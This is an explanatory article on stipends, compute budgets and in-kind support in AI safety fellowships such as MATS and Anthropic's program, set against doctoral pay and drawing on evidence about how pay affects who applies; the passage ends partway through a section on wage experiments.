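# Stipends and compute budgets in AI safety fellowships: how much programs offer and what difference it makes

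## What the fellowships offer, and how it compares with academic pay

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by pursuing goals their developers never intended. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a paid research placement with a mentor that usually lasts three to six months and is not regular employment. Both nonprofits and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) run fellowships. One of the largest nonprofit programs is MATS (formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which brings fellows to Berkeley and London and pairs them with outside mentors, many of them from frontier labs. Pay varies widely between programs, and offers have risen steeply since 2023. People in the field disagree about whether generous funding attracts better researchers or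 just means that the same budget supports fewer of them.

The work looks similar across programs. At Anthropic, staff researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one, shapes it with a mentor and works on it for four months, aiming to publish a paper. Applicants need no PhD or earlier publications, and fellows have no guarantee of a job at the end.

### Stipend, compute budget and in-kind support

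The stipend is the money a fellow lives on. The compute budget is money or credits for renting processors and paying for calls to AI models, and the fellow cannot keep it as income. Many programs also provide housing, meals, travel and office space.

Programs have practical reasons to keep compute separate from the stipend. Experiments vary widely in cost, and a fellow who had to pay for both rent and processors out of one sum would have a reason to pick cheaper experiments. A separate budget also lets a program shift money between projects. Anthropic gave its first fellows a shared pool, worth about $10,000 per fellow per month, for compute, human data and other research costs, so an expensive project could use money left over from a cheaper one. Programs can also choose who controls a separate compute budget. When OpenAI funded graduate students in 2023, it hoped to pay the compute money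 directly to the students rather than through their universities, because it wanted the students to decide what to run.

Some programs offer research money but no stipend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and compute, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but does not cover tuition or living costs.

### The offers since December 2023

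OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program announced in December 2023, included a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the program. It is unclear how much he paid, though a commenter on a forum post by Yadav said, without giving a source, that it was half or more. The fellowship was looser than later ones because students had no assigned mentor. OpenAI offered them a Slack group and planned office hours, and asked for a short email each quarter and public results at the end.

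Anthropic's program started smaller and paid more per month. For its first cohort, which began in March 2025, it planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months at $2,100 a week. The program was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic raised the stipend to $3,850 a week and compute to about $15,000 a month, but cut the program to four months, so a fellow's total stipend rose much less than the weekly rate, from $54,600 to about $66,700.

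That rate is now out of date for at least part of the program. Anthropic offers $4,615 a week to fellows starting in the economics and policy workstream in January 2027, 20% more than the $3,850 it paid in June 2026. A University of Chicago funding listing from July still gave the old figure for the wider program, so the increase came in the second half of the year. Anthropic's program page doesn't give a stipend for the safety workstream and refers applicants to the job posting, but safety fellows will probably get the higher rate too, since both workstreams paid $3,850 earlier in 2026. The weekly rate rose by about half for fellows in Britain, from £2,310 to £3,440, and in Canada, from C$4,300 to C$6,470, which closed much of the gap with American fellows.

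OpenAI returned to fellowships in April 2026. Its Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with mentors from the company and desks at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that also hosts Anthropic's fellows. OpenAI (2026) promises a monthly stipend and compute support but gives no amounts. Figures of $3,850 a week and more than $111,000 in total have circulated, but they are inconsistent. The program lasts about 21 weeks, which would come to about $81,000 at the weekly rate.

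MATS cut its stipend in 2023 but has raised its offer twice within a year. In Summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute over 12 weeks. For the ten-week Autumn 2026 cohort, the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year, it advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. For Winter 2027, which runs from January 19 to April 10, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, with compute of up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 a month on technical ones.

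MATS counted a month as four weeks in its Autumn offer. Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) lists the Autumn totals as $12,500 and $20,000, which match the monthly rates only if ten weeks make two and a half months. On the same count, the stipend was $1,250 a week in both Summer and Autumn, and it is $1,600 a week in Winter, or $19,200 for the whole program. (If MATS has switched to calendar months for Winter, the annualized stipend is about 8% lower than in the table below.) A directory of programs, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), still lists $1,250 a week for Winter 2027, but that is the Autumn rate, and MATS's own post is more reliable.

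The compute budget at MATS has grown much faster than the stipend. Between Summer 2026 and Winter 2027, the stipend rose by 28%, while the compute budget on technical tracks rose from $1,000 a week to a maximum of $4,000. MATS announced the new amounts in its application posts without giving a reason for them. At Anthropic, the stipend has grown faster than the compute budget. The stipend has more than doubled since the first cohort, while the compute budget has grown by half and did not rise with the latest stipend increase. A technical fellow at MATS can now spend up to two and a half times their stipend on compute, whereas an Anthropic fellow on the new rate has a compute budget smaller than their stipend.

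Smaller programs mostly offer about as much as MATS. The directory lists the Astra Fellowship, a five-month program at Constellation, at $8,400 a month plus roughly $15,000 for compute. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks and adds food, office space and travel support. The *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, a nine-week program in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offered students and recent graduates $10,000, up to another $10,000 in compute, weekday meals and free housing for those from elsewhere.

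### Beside a doctoral stipend

The usual academic alternative for a young researcher is a funded doctorate. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, among the most sought-after awards of its kind, pays $37,000 a year. The minimum stipend for publicly funded doctoral students in the United Kingdom is £21,805 from October 2026.

The table shows every stipend as a rounded amount per calendar month and per year. It also includes two offers for senior people that Anthropic opened in autumn 2026.

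| Program | Length | Stipend or pay per month | Annualized | Compute per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, announced December 2023 | 1 year | $6,250 | $75,000 | $6,250, including other research costs |
| Anthropic Fellows, March 2025 | 6 months | $9,100 | $109,200 | about $10,000, pooled, including other research costs |
| Astra Fellowship, January 2026 | 5 months | $8,400 | $100,800 | about $15,000 |
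| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $16,700 | $200,200 | about $15,000 |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,400 | $65,000 | $4,300 |
| Summer Research Fellowship, Cambridge, MA, 2026 | 9 weeks | $4,800 | $57,800 | up to $4,800 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | 21 weeks | no official figure | no official figure | no official figure |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,400 | $65,000 | $8,700 |
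| Anthropic Fellows (economics and policy), January 2027 | 4 months | $20,000 | $240,000 | about $15,000 |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,900 | $83,200 | up to $17,300 technical, $8,700 other |
| LASR Labs, Summer 2027 | 13 weeks | £5,000 | £60,000 | no figure |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, January 2027 | 4 months | $25,000–$41,700 | $300,000–$500,000 | no figure |
| Anthropic Residency, opened autumn 2026 | 6 weeks to 6 months | $29,200–$41,700 | $350,000–$500,000 | dedicated budget, no figure |
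| US National Science Foundation doctoral fellowship | 3 years | $3,100 | $37,000 | none |
| UK minimum doctoral stipend, October 2026 | usually 3 to 4 years | £1,800 | £21,805 | none |

Every fellowship with a known stipend pays well above doctoral rates. The nine-week student program in Massachusetts has the lowest rate in the table, but annualized it is still about 1.5 times the American doctoral stipend. MATS's Winter rate is a little over twice that stipend, and Anthropic's new rate is 6.5 times. An Anthropic fellow will receive about $80,000 for four months, more than a National Science Foundation fellow gets in two years. The gap is at least as wide in Britain, where £3,440 a week is just over eight times the doctoral minimum.

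Annualized figures make short programs look more generous than they are. A MATS fellow receives $19,200 in total, which annualizes to $83,200, and then needs another position in April. A doctoral student can expect several years of income, and the funder normally pays the university's fees as well. The gap between placements matters less at MATS because fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. Anthropic mentions a possible extension in its posting but doesn't say how likely fellows are to get one.

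Doctoral pay is also the wrong comparison for some fellows. It suits a 23-year-old choosing between MATS and graduate school, but the mid-career engineers whom Anthropic first had in mind would have been leaving a salary, and many would have taken a pay cut at $2,100 a week.

### What a free room is worth

The table leaves out in-kind support, which is a large part of the MATS package. *Applying to MATS* lists a private room, catered meals, travel to and from the program, and office space for fellows. In London, MATS gives money for housing instead of a room, according to the cleverhack directory. Anthropic's postings list benefits and a shared workspace, but no housing or meals.

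A rough price for this support makes the two offers easier to compare. Suppose that a furnished room in Berkeley on a short let costs $500 a week, food costs $35 a day and the journey costs $600. These are round guesses for illustration. Over 12 weeks they come to:

- room: $6,000
- food: $2,940
- travel: $600
- total: $9,540

With the estimated value of housing and meals added to its $19,200 stipend, MATS's Winter 2027 package is worth about $28,700. An Anthropic fellow receives $4,615 a week, or about $55,400 over the same 12 weeks, and pays for rent and food out of it. Both programs expect 40 hours a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* and Anthropic's posting, so hours don't explain the difference. Including housing and meals raises MATS's offer from about a third of Anthropic's to about half. Doubling the assumed rent would still leave a gap of more than $20,000.

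The comparison with a doctorate shifts more. Twelve weeks of the National Science Foundation stipend, which American doctoral fellows have to live on, come to about $8,500. At these prices, MATS's room, meals and travel alone are worth more than that.

Free housing is worth more to some fellows than others. It spares someone who arrives from abroad, or who is still paying rent in another city, the trouble and cost of a second lease. A fellow who already lives in Berkeley with a family gains little from a private room and would probably prefer cash.

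### Anthropic's offers to senior people

In late 2026 Anthropic opened two higher-paying programs. The Anthropic Residency takes professors in quantitative fields, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers for six weeks, three months or six months, at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A British version pays £265,000 to £375,000, according to Jobmeerkat's listing *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). A six-month resident at the top of the American scale would receive $250,000, about three times what an entry-level fellow will receive for four months.

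Residents do not need a background in machine learning, and their time includes self-study and talks to bring them up to date. Many fellows are also beginners, but Anthropic is paying residents for judgment they have already acquired elsewhere. It argues in its announcement that as models become more capable, the scarce skill in AI research is framing an agenda and deciding "what is worth doing", and that senior people from physics or mathematics often have this skill. The Residency takes people who have shown that they can lead and tries to move them into a new subject, whereas an entry fellowship tests over four months whether people who may never have led a project can do research.

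The second program is less about changing careers. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, from January 12 to May 8, 2027, to people with a PhD or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the new entry-level stipend by a quarter. Fellows will use Claude on open problems in their own disciplines, and will write tests and training tasks for questions that have no single checkable answer. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and a legal scholar might assemble a dataset on law relevant to AI policy. Much of this is expert work on Anthropic's own product, done with internal tools, whereas entry-level fellows mostly use public models and outside infrastructure. Applicants are expected to be enthusiastic about AI that reasons well on hard questions,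 but the posting doesn't require them to move into safety research afterwards.

MATS also has a senior tier, the Residency. According to the cleverhack directory, it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, has no fixed cap on compute and takes up to 30 people a year. Residents pursue their own long-term research agendas with advisers and considerable independence, and one of the three tracks can lead to founding a new organization.

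## The arguments for generous and for modest stipends

Most of this argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. As the movement's funding grew in the early 2020s, its members argued over what its organizations should pay. Critics of high pay didn't want staff to struggle, but they objected to salaries above $150,000 or above the market rate. One suggestion was to cap salaries at about 80% of what a company would pay for the same work. That debate was about permanent jobs at small charities. An argument that holds for those salaries may fail for stipends, because a fellowship ends after a few months, fellows don't hire anyone, and programs turn away most applicants.

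### The case for paying more

Engineers and experienced researchers can earn several times a typical stipend, and a program that wants them has to cover part of the difference. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews about AI assurance (the testing and checking of AI systems), suggests that people will accept a pay cut of at most about 50% for work they believe in. Its example is a neurosurgeon who earns more than $1 million. An organization might consider $200,000 very generous because nobody else there earns as much, but still lose the candidate. By the 50% standard, MATS's Winter 2027 offer, including housing, meals and travel, would be enough for people earning up to about $250,000 a year, and Anthropic's new rate would be enough for those earning up to $480,000.

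The same essay gives a reason to doubt that money alone will attract such people. They also want at least two years of security and a role that looks impressive on a CV, and a four-month placement can't offer that security however much it pays. Short projects work better for people early in their careers, who have less salary to give up. A program that pays everyone enough to attract a senior engineer therefore overpays most of its fellows. That may be why Anthropic and MATS offer their highest pay in separate programs for senior people.

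Lost salary is only part of what an engineer risks. *Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to AI safety work, points out that most software jobs at effective altruism organizations do little for a career in industry, and that the lost future earnings could easily exceed the pay cut. This argument applies poorly to fellowships, since a few months of supervised machine learning research that ends in a paper will raise many engineers' market value. The essay's point about savings applies better, because a fellow who quits a job may have no other job to go to in month five, and a larger stipend helps pay for the search.

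The time it takes to apply also matters when few applicants are accepted. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance Rate Fellowship* advises people with busy schedules or well-paid alternatives to set a higher bar for applying. If an engineer values their time at $150 an hour and the application takes ten hours, then at a 3.5% chance of success the fellowship must be worth about $43,000 more to them than their current job to justify applying. A higher stipend helps make up that difference, but it also attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chances.

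People with children, student debt or medical bills may care about AI risk as much as a 23-year-old with family money and still be unable to live on $1,250 a week. A low stipend excludes committed people like these along with the uncommitted, and it doesn't deter weak applicants who have no better offer.

A program could help these people more cheaply with a supplement for rent or childcare than by raising everyone's stipend, which also gives money to people who would have come anyway. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. But a supplement works only if applicants know about it and are willing to discuss their finances with the people selecting them. A low advertised stipend may deter some people before they learn about the supplement.

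High pay can also draw the attention of people who have never heard of the field. *Considerations on Compensation* argues that most software engineers don't know what effective altruism is, but they know what the big technology companies pay and would talk about a nonprofit that matched it. Fellowships now get this kind of publicity, as in Built In's article *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Both lab programs also aimed to recruit outsiders. OpenAI wanted its 2023 grants to bring new people into the field, and Anthropic launched its fellowship in the belief that technically skilled people can speed up safety work whatever their previous experience.

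Programs already have plenty of applicants, which weakens this argument. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that applications from prospective fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022 and 4.3% in Summer 2025, while offering a stipend far below Anthropic's. Another thousand beginners would add little. Publicity is worth paying for when it reaches people the programs lack, such as experienced engineers, but headlines about weekly pay don't target them.

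### The case for paying less

A nonprofit with a fixed budget can support fewer fellows if it pays each of them more. At MATS's Winter 2027 rate, $1 million covers 12 weeks of stipends for 52 fellows, compared with 18 at Anthropic's rate.

Stipends are only part of what a fellow costs. A technical fellow at MATS who used the full compute budget of $48,000, plus about $9,500 in housing, food and travel, would cost roughly $76,700 before any spending on staff or mentors. Doubling the stipend would bring that to $95,900, and the same budget would then support a fifth fewer fellows. The raise is worthwhile if it makes the average fellow's work at least 25% more valuable, which will seem plausible to anyone who thinks a few researchers produce most of the progress. For projects that need no compute, the same raise would reduce the number of fellows by two-fifths. These tradeoffs matter less for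 labs, because Anthropic's stipend money would not otherwise go to MATS.

SPAR, a remote, part-time research program, pays no stipends. It accepted about 300 people in one 2025 batch, around three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows, but he concedes that the programs differ in other ways. A student working from home for a few hours a week will get less done than a full-time fellow, regardless of pay.

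Critics of high salaries in effective altruism worried more about the motives of the people they would attract than about their number. A researcher who cares less about the mission may choose a more interesting question over a more useful one. A manager who cares less may hire similar people, and over several years the organization's purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it. These risks are much smaller with fellows, who work under a mentor and don't hire anyone.

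The worry makes more sense when applied to what fellows do next, because they go on to become mentors and research leads. An alumnus of the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts commented on Kidd's post that most people in the eighth were very concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but some had never really thought about them. The alumnus suspected that some people wanted MATS on their CV as a step toward a doctorate or a well-paid lab job. MATS's stipend can hardly explain that, since it was modest by the standards of the industry they hoped to join. A program that cut its stipend would still attract careerists as long as its alumni got good jobs.

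People also disagree about how much researchers need to be motivated by the mission. A MATS mentor in the same discussion cared less about whether technical researchers worry about catastrophe than about whether they want to understand how intelligence works. That mentor was also unhappy with the recent cohorts and thought most of their projects looked shallow.

Small programs object that when a rich program raises its stipend, they must match it or settle for the applicants it rejects. If every program raises its stipend, the same people can end up in the same programs at greater expense. In the effective altruism debate, defenders of high pay replied that people can use salaries to judge where funders think they will do the most good. Salaries are a tolerable guide when donors set them with impact in mind, but a poor one when a lab is among the bidders. Anthropic pays nearly three times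 MATS's weekly stipend because it has revenue from selling AI, and nobody has shown that its mentors are three times as useful as MATS's.

The programs can't easily agree on a common rate either. American antitrust law generally forbids employers from fixing pay among themselves, and calling the pay a "stipend" may not exempt a program. A foundation that supports several programs could set limits as a condition of its grants, but it couldn't impose them on the labs.

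Finally, some people value modest pay because accepting it shows commitment. Applicants can learn what selectors like to hear, but giving up $3,000 a week is hard to fake. Opponents in the salary debate answered that willingness to sacrifice is a different trait from good judgment about what would help. Many charity workers accept low pay without any interest in AI risk, and some very committed people refuse it.

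The signal is weaker still for a fellowship, because the sacrifice lasts 12 weeks and may lead to a job at a lab that pays several times as much. Ambitious people take unpaid internships in law and politics for the same reason. Accepting a low stipend at a prestigious program is therefore weak evidence of motive, and I would expect to learn more from asking a few direct questions about AI risk.

### Mentors and selection

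Stipends matter less if something else limits the number of good fellows. One common view is that the field has too few senior people and each can properly supervise only a few beginners, so higher stipends just attract more applicants for the same places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships already accept fewer than 3% of applicants, even though the field's programs together expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026.

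Yet many of those programs also take fewer fellows than they have room for, which a shortage of mentors doesn't explain. MATS doesn't lack mentor applicants either. It accepted only 27% of them for Winter 2026, and mentor applications were growing faster than fellow applications. Programs seem to lack people they trust, both as mentors and as fellows.

The way programs select fellows may be part of the problem. A contributor to the discussion of *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* complains that staff often recruit alongside their main work, without an agreed description of a good candidate, and so make cautious choices and favor people they already know. If so, a program might find more good fellows by hiring a skilled recruiter than by spending the same money on larger stipends.

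Kidd's post started a long dispute about how far programs can rely on selection. The post was about growing the field, but the reasoning also applies to stipends, because raising them is one way to enlarge an applicant pool. Kidd argued that if outreach brings in many weak candidates, programs such as MATS can keep their standards high at a later stage. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that they can't, because people who want the field's money and status learn to imitate whatever selectors reward, which makes every test less informative. He compared this to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Another commenter added that screening takes up skilled people's time and that good candidates are easier to miss in a larger pool.

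Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program, citing mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. Habryka thought the typical participant had clearly become worse, and suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else. Kidd basically agreed with this explanation, but considered the change a good thing. So they were largely measuring different qualities. MATS can probably select for coding and research ability from a pool of any size, but its rising scores don't show whether it can do the same for motivation or strategic judgment.

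A hypothetical example shows why this matters for stipends. Suppose a program has 600 committed applicants and 200 uncommitted ones, and its interviews pass 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. About 11% of those who pass are uncommitted. The program then raises its stipend and gets 700 committed applicants and 1,300 uncommitted ones. With the same interviews, the uncommitted share of those who pass rises to 41%. To return to 11%, the interviews would have to pass only about 5% of uncommitted applicants while still passing 80% of committed ones. A program that could do this would benefit from the higher stipend, because it would have 80 more committed people to choose from.

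Another participant in the thread said that investment banks and trading firms cope with many applicants who say the right things. But those firms soon find out who makes money, while a safety program may wait years to learn whether a fellow's research was useful. The MATS alumnus proposed giving applicants a simple test, without internet access, on why AI systems might seek power or develop unexpected preferences. It would screen out people who have never thought about the subject, but not those who have studied it to get in.

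### Offers from the labs

Critics worry about where fellows go to work after a fellowship funded by a lab. Over 40% of Anthropic's first cohort joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. The program now also covers subjects other than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks for January 2027 in reinforcement learning and in machine learning systems and performance, and skills in both help make models more capable.

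OpenAI's program also drew suspicion because of its timing. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company announced the program hours after The New Yorker wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which had worked on the risks of much more powerful AI. The timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, but outside researchers on five-month placements can't do the job of a permanent internal team.

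A good defense of lab-funded programs is that companies building the most capable AI need strong safety teams, some experiments require access to those companies' unreleased models, and beginners learn quickly among experienced colleagues. Kidd would like to see more safety researchers at Anthropic and at the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Habryka doubts that lab safety teams have made models much safer, and thinks that working at a lab pressures people to understate the danger.

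Recruiters can also misjudge what newcomers will do. One commenter helped at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, between 2018 and 2020. The most obvious effect they recalled having on a participant was that the person became interested in AI safety, quit a job in another field and went to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. By Kidd's estimate, only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies of all kinds.

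The MATS figures also suggest that the stipend isn't the main reason people join labs. Even fellows of a nonprofit program go to companies, because companies offer high salaries, large amounts of compute and prestige. If MATS matched Anthropic's stipend, it might attract some fellows for three months, but they might still join Anthropic afterward. Some critics ask why charitable money should train staff for rich employers. A lab-funded stipend is better in this respect, since the company pays for its own recruits.

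Lab money probably has more influence on what fellows study. Anthropic's fellows start from ideas its staff pitch, and someone who wants to investigate whether labs should slow down is unlikely to find that project among them. A well-paid independent fellowship would give that person an alternative.

### What the two sides would need to know

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

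- How many strong candidates decline a place, or never apply, because of the stipend? The case for raising it depends on there being many of them, and on their coming for a sum that programs could afford.
- Do the extra applicants care less about AI risk, and do they choose different research or different jobs as a result?
- Can selectors recognize mission motivation when applicants have $80,000 to gain by pretending?
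- Would another $100,000 produce more good research if a program spent it on stipends, on extra places, or on mentors and recruiters?
- Would the fellows who join labs have gone there anyway, and do they reduce the risks once they arrive?

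## Evidence on how stipends change who applies

### The stipend cut at MATS

The best evidence from AI safety itself comes from MATS, which cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, after its Summer 2023 program because alumni had said they would have come for less. MATS had asked them for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for free. The rest gave an average of $3,486. The new rate would have met the minimum of 85% of the alumni, and it was still higher than at comparable academic programs. Constellation then adopted the same rate for its winter programs.

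Some alumni said their answers were low because they had savings, a job they could return to, or free housing and food from the program. The $2,160 is therefore what they needed in addition to housing and food, and a fellow at Anthropic, which provides neither, would need more.

MATS named two weaknesses in the survey. Alumni already knew how much the program had helped them, which applicants can't know, and people who had found $40 an hour too low never became alumni, so they weren't surveyed. The second weakness matters less for estimating the effect of a cut than of a raise, because the people a cut would drive away had come at the old rate and were in the sample. They made up about 15% of it, equivalent to nine people in a cohort of 60. MATS had heard of only one person who stayed away because of the lower stipend, but people who don't apply rarely say why. MATS also didn't report who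 the 15% were, which matters because losing experienced engineers would hurt more than losing students with good summer jobs.

MATS estimated that it could take about 18 more fellows at the lower rate. A stipend for ten 40-hour weeks was $12,000 at the new rate, down from $16,000. The 63 fellows in Winter 2023–24 received $756,000 in total, which would have paid for 47 people at the old rate of $40 an hour, so the lower rate accounts for 16 of the extra places. The other two probably come from savings on an earlier training phase, in which 24 people received $4,800 each. Paying them at the old rate would have cost another $38,400, or the stipends of about two fellows. A footnote in the retrospective says only that the budget wasn't really fixed, since cheaper places might attract more donations.

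The estimate seems to leave out housing, food and travel, which come to about $8,000 per fellow over ten weeks at the prices assumed earlier. If the same budget had to cover these costs too, the cut would have paid for 10 or 11 extra places. A separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends, which may have given MATS a reason to count them alone.

After MATS cut its stipend by 25%, applications fell 7%, from 461 for Summer 2023 to 429 for the following winter. The share of fellows who had a PhD or were working on one rose from 23% to 28%. However, a winter program suits different people from a summer one, and growing interest in AI may have hidden some of the cut's effect. According to a MATS analysis of its selection process, about 2,200 people applied for Summer 2026, when the stipend worked out at $31.25 an hour. Applications had grown fivefold while the hourly rate had barely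 changed, so a raise doesn't explain the growth.

### Mentors' ratings of motivation

MATS mentors also rated each fellow in the first lower-paid cohort out of 10 for mission motivation, meaning how far the fellow was driven by reducing risks from AI rather than by pay or status. A 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8, and 85% of fellows got at least a 6.

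A critic in the discussion of the retrospective still worried that fellows wanted lab jobs for the prestige. Many of the mentors worked at frontier labs or closely with them, and the critic thought that mentors who had chosen that career themselves might be poor judges of it.

MATS replied by breaking down the ratings by type of mentor. Lab mentors gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or higher, while other mentors gave an average of 8.0 and rated 90% of theirs at 6 or higher. Of the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. MATS concluded that lab mentors were stricter judges, had less motivated fellows, or both. The critic thought the second explanation was much more likely, and that lab mentors would be the more lenient group if both rated the same people.

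We can't settle this from the breakdown, because each mentor rated only their own fellows. The numbers are also tiny, since mentors evaluated 56 fellows that winter, so about eight scored 5 or lower, and 63% of those is about five people.

The ratings also don't show what effect the pay cut had. MATS published no comparable ratings for the summer before, and it changed other things at the same time, including most of its mentors and the use of a programming test in selection. In addition, the ratings cover only people who got in. A selection effect (a change in who applies or accepts because of the terms of the offer) would show up first among applicants, whose motivation nobody rated.

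Fellows who received the lower stipend were still interested in the labs. When MATS asked them which organizations they wanted at its career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS pointed out that most fellows were working on subjects in which the labs have leading teams.

### Where fellows went afterwards

Later careers might be a better test of motivation than a mentor's impression, but the available figures describe different groups:

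- In a 2024 survey of alumni from before the cut, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found 49% in alignment jobs or internships and 29% doing alignment research independently.
- Among the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension after the first lower-paid program, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.
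- In 2026, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security.

Fellows in an extension have already chosen to continue, so they should do better than a whole cohort. The 2026 figure combines people paid at both rates and counts security as well as safety. These numbers show that most MATS fellows stay in the field, including many who joined at the lower rate, but not whether a different stipend would have kept more of them.

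Anthropic's figures are even harder to interpret. The figure of 40% for first-cohort fellows who joined the company dates from December 2025, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*. In its call for applications to the January 2027 cohort, when more than 200 people had taken part, Anthropic said that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined. If better pay attracted people who mainly wanted a job at Anthropic, we might expect the share to have risen. But the share also depends on how many people the company wants to hire, and a larger program has more fellows competing for those jobs.

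### Doctoral fellowships

Evidence from doctoral funding covers far more people. *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman, Chang and Chiang, 2009) used records of more than 200,000 applicants to the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship between 1952 and 2004. The foundation raised its stipend from $3,900 in 1979 to $14,000 in 1991, let it fall behind graduate pay for most of the 1990s, and then doubled it within a few years. The researchers divided the stipend by the average earnings of young college graduates and compared this ratio with the number of applicants in nine fields, allowing for separate trends in each field.

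A 10% higher stipend brought 8 to 10% more applications. The number of applicants with very high scores on the GRE, the standard test for graduate admission, rose more, by about 12%. Winners' scores also rose, by 2.9 points on the quantitative test and 3.5 on the verbal one, on a scale from 200 to 800, but their college grades didn't change.

Freeman and colleagues also estimated that if the foundation instead gave 10% more awards, winners' average scores would fall by 1.1 points on the quantitative test and 2.2 on the verbal one. They concluded that there were enough good applicants for a sizable expansion without much loss of measured skill. This mildly supports MATS's decision to offer more places at lower pay. However, small changes in test scores are weak evidence about research ability, and a program that cares mostly about its two or three best fellows may not care about the average.

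The researchers treated changes in the stipend as policy decisions unrelated to the job market, but a review committee in 1999 recommended a raise partly because applications had been falling. If applications would have recovered anyway, the study overstates the raise's effect. Applications also rose by about 10% for each percentage point of graduate unemployment, as much as for a 10% raise, so a few years of high unemployment can be mistaken for the effect of a larger stipend. The analysis adjusts for unemployment, but only from 1979 onward.

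If the estimate applied to MATS, its 25% stipend cut would have reduced the number of applicants by a fifth to a quarter, but the number fell by 7%. The two kinds of applicant may respond differently, since a doctoral student lives on the stipend for three years and a MATS fellow for ten weeks with free meals. Many applicants to the doctoral fellowship would have gone to graduate school without it, so the extra applications don't necessarily mean extra scientists.

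### Three experiments on pay and motivation

Some critics fear that money attracts the wrong people, and test scores can't show whether they are right. Economists have tested this directly in public-sector and charity recruitment, with conflicting results.

In 2011, Mexico's government was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly varied the advertised wage across 106 recruitment sites, with 65 offering 5,000 pesos a month and 41 offering 3,750. All applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

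The higher wage attracted abler applicants who were at least as motivated. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, reports that applicants offered the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service, and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. The higher wage also raised the acceptance rate for job offers from 43% to 58% and made people willing to travel farther. Applicants had reason to overstate their motivation because they wanted the job, but that was true at both wages. The study didn't track recruits after they started work.

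Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, found nearly the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and sell goods such as soap and salt. They received no salary, only a margin on what they sold. Because earnings varied widely, Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways. In some villages the advertisement gave the most that existing workers earned in a month, 200,000 shillings (about $59). In others it gave the average, or the minimum of 7,000 shillings. Actual pay was the same everywhere.

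The highest figure brought more applicants but put off the most socially minded. Compared with villages that saw the lowest figure, women who had volunteered in health work were 36% less likely to apply, while those who had never volunteered were three times as likely. When Deserranno let the women who were hired donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some of them must have been disappointed by what they actually earned, but differences in social motivation explained about 40% of the gap. More socially motivated workers also performed better.

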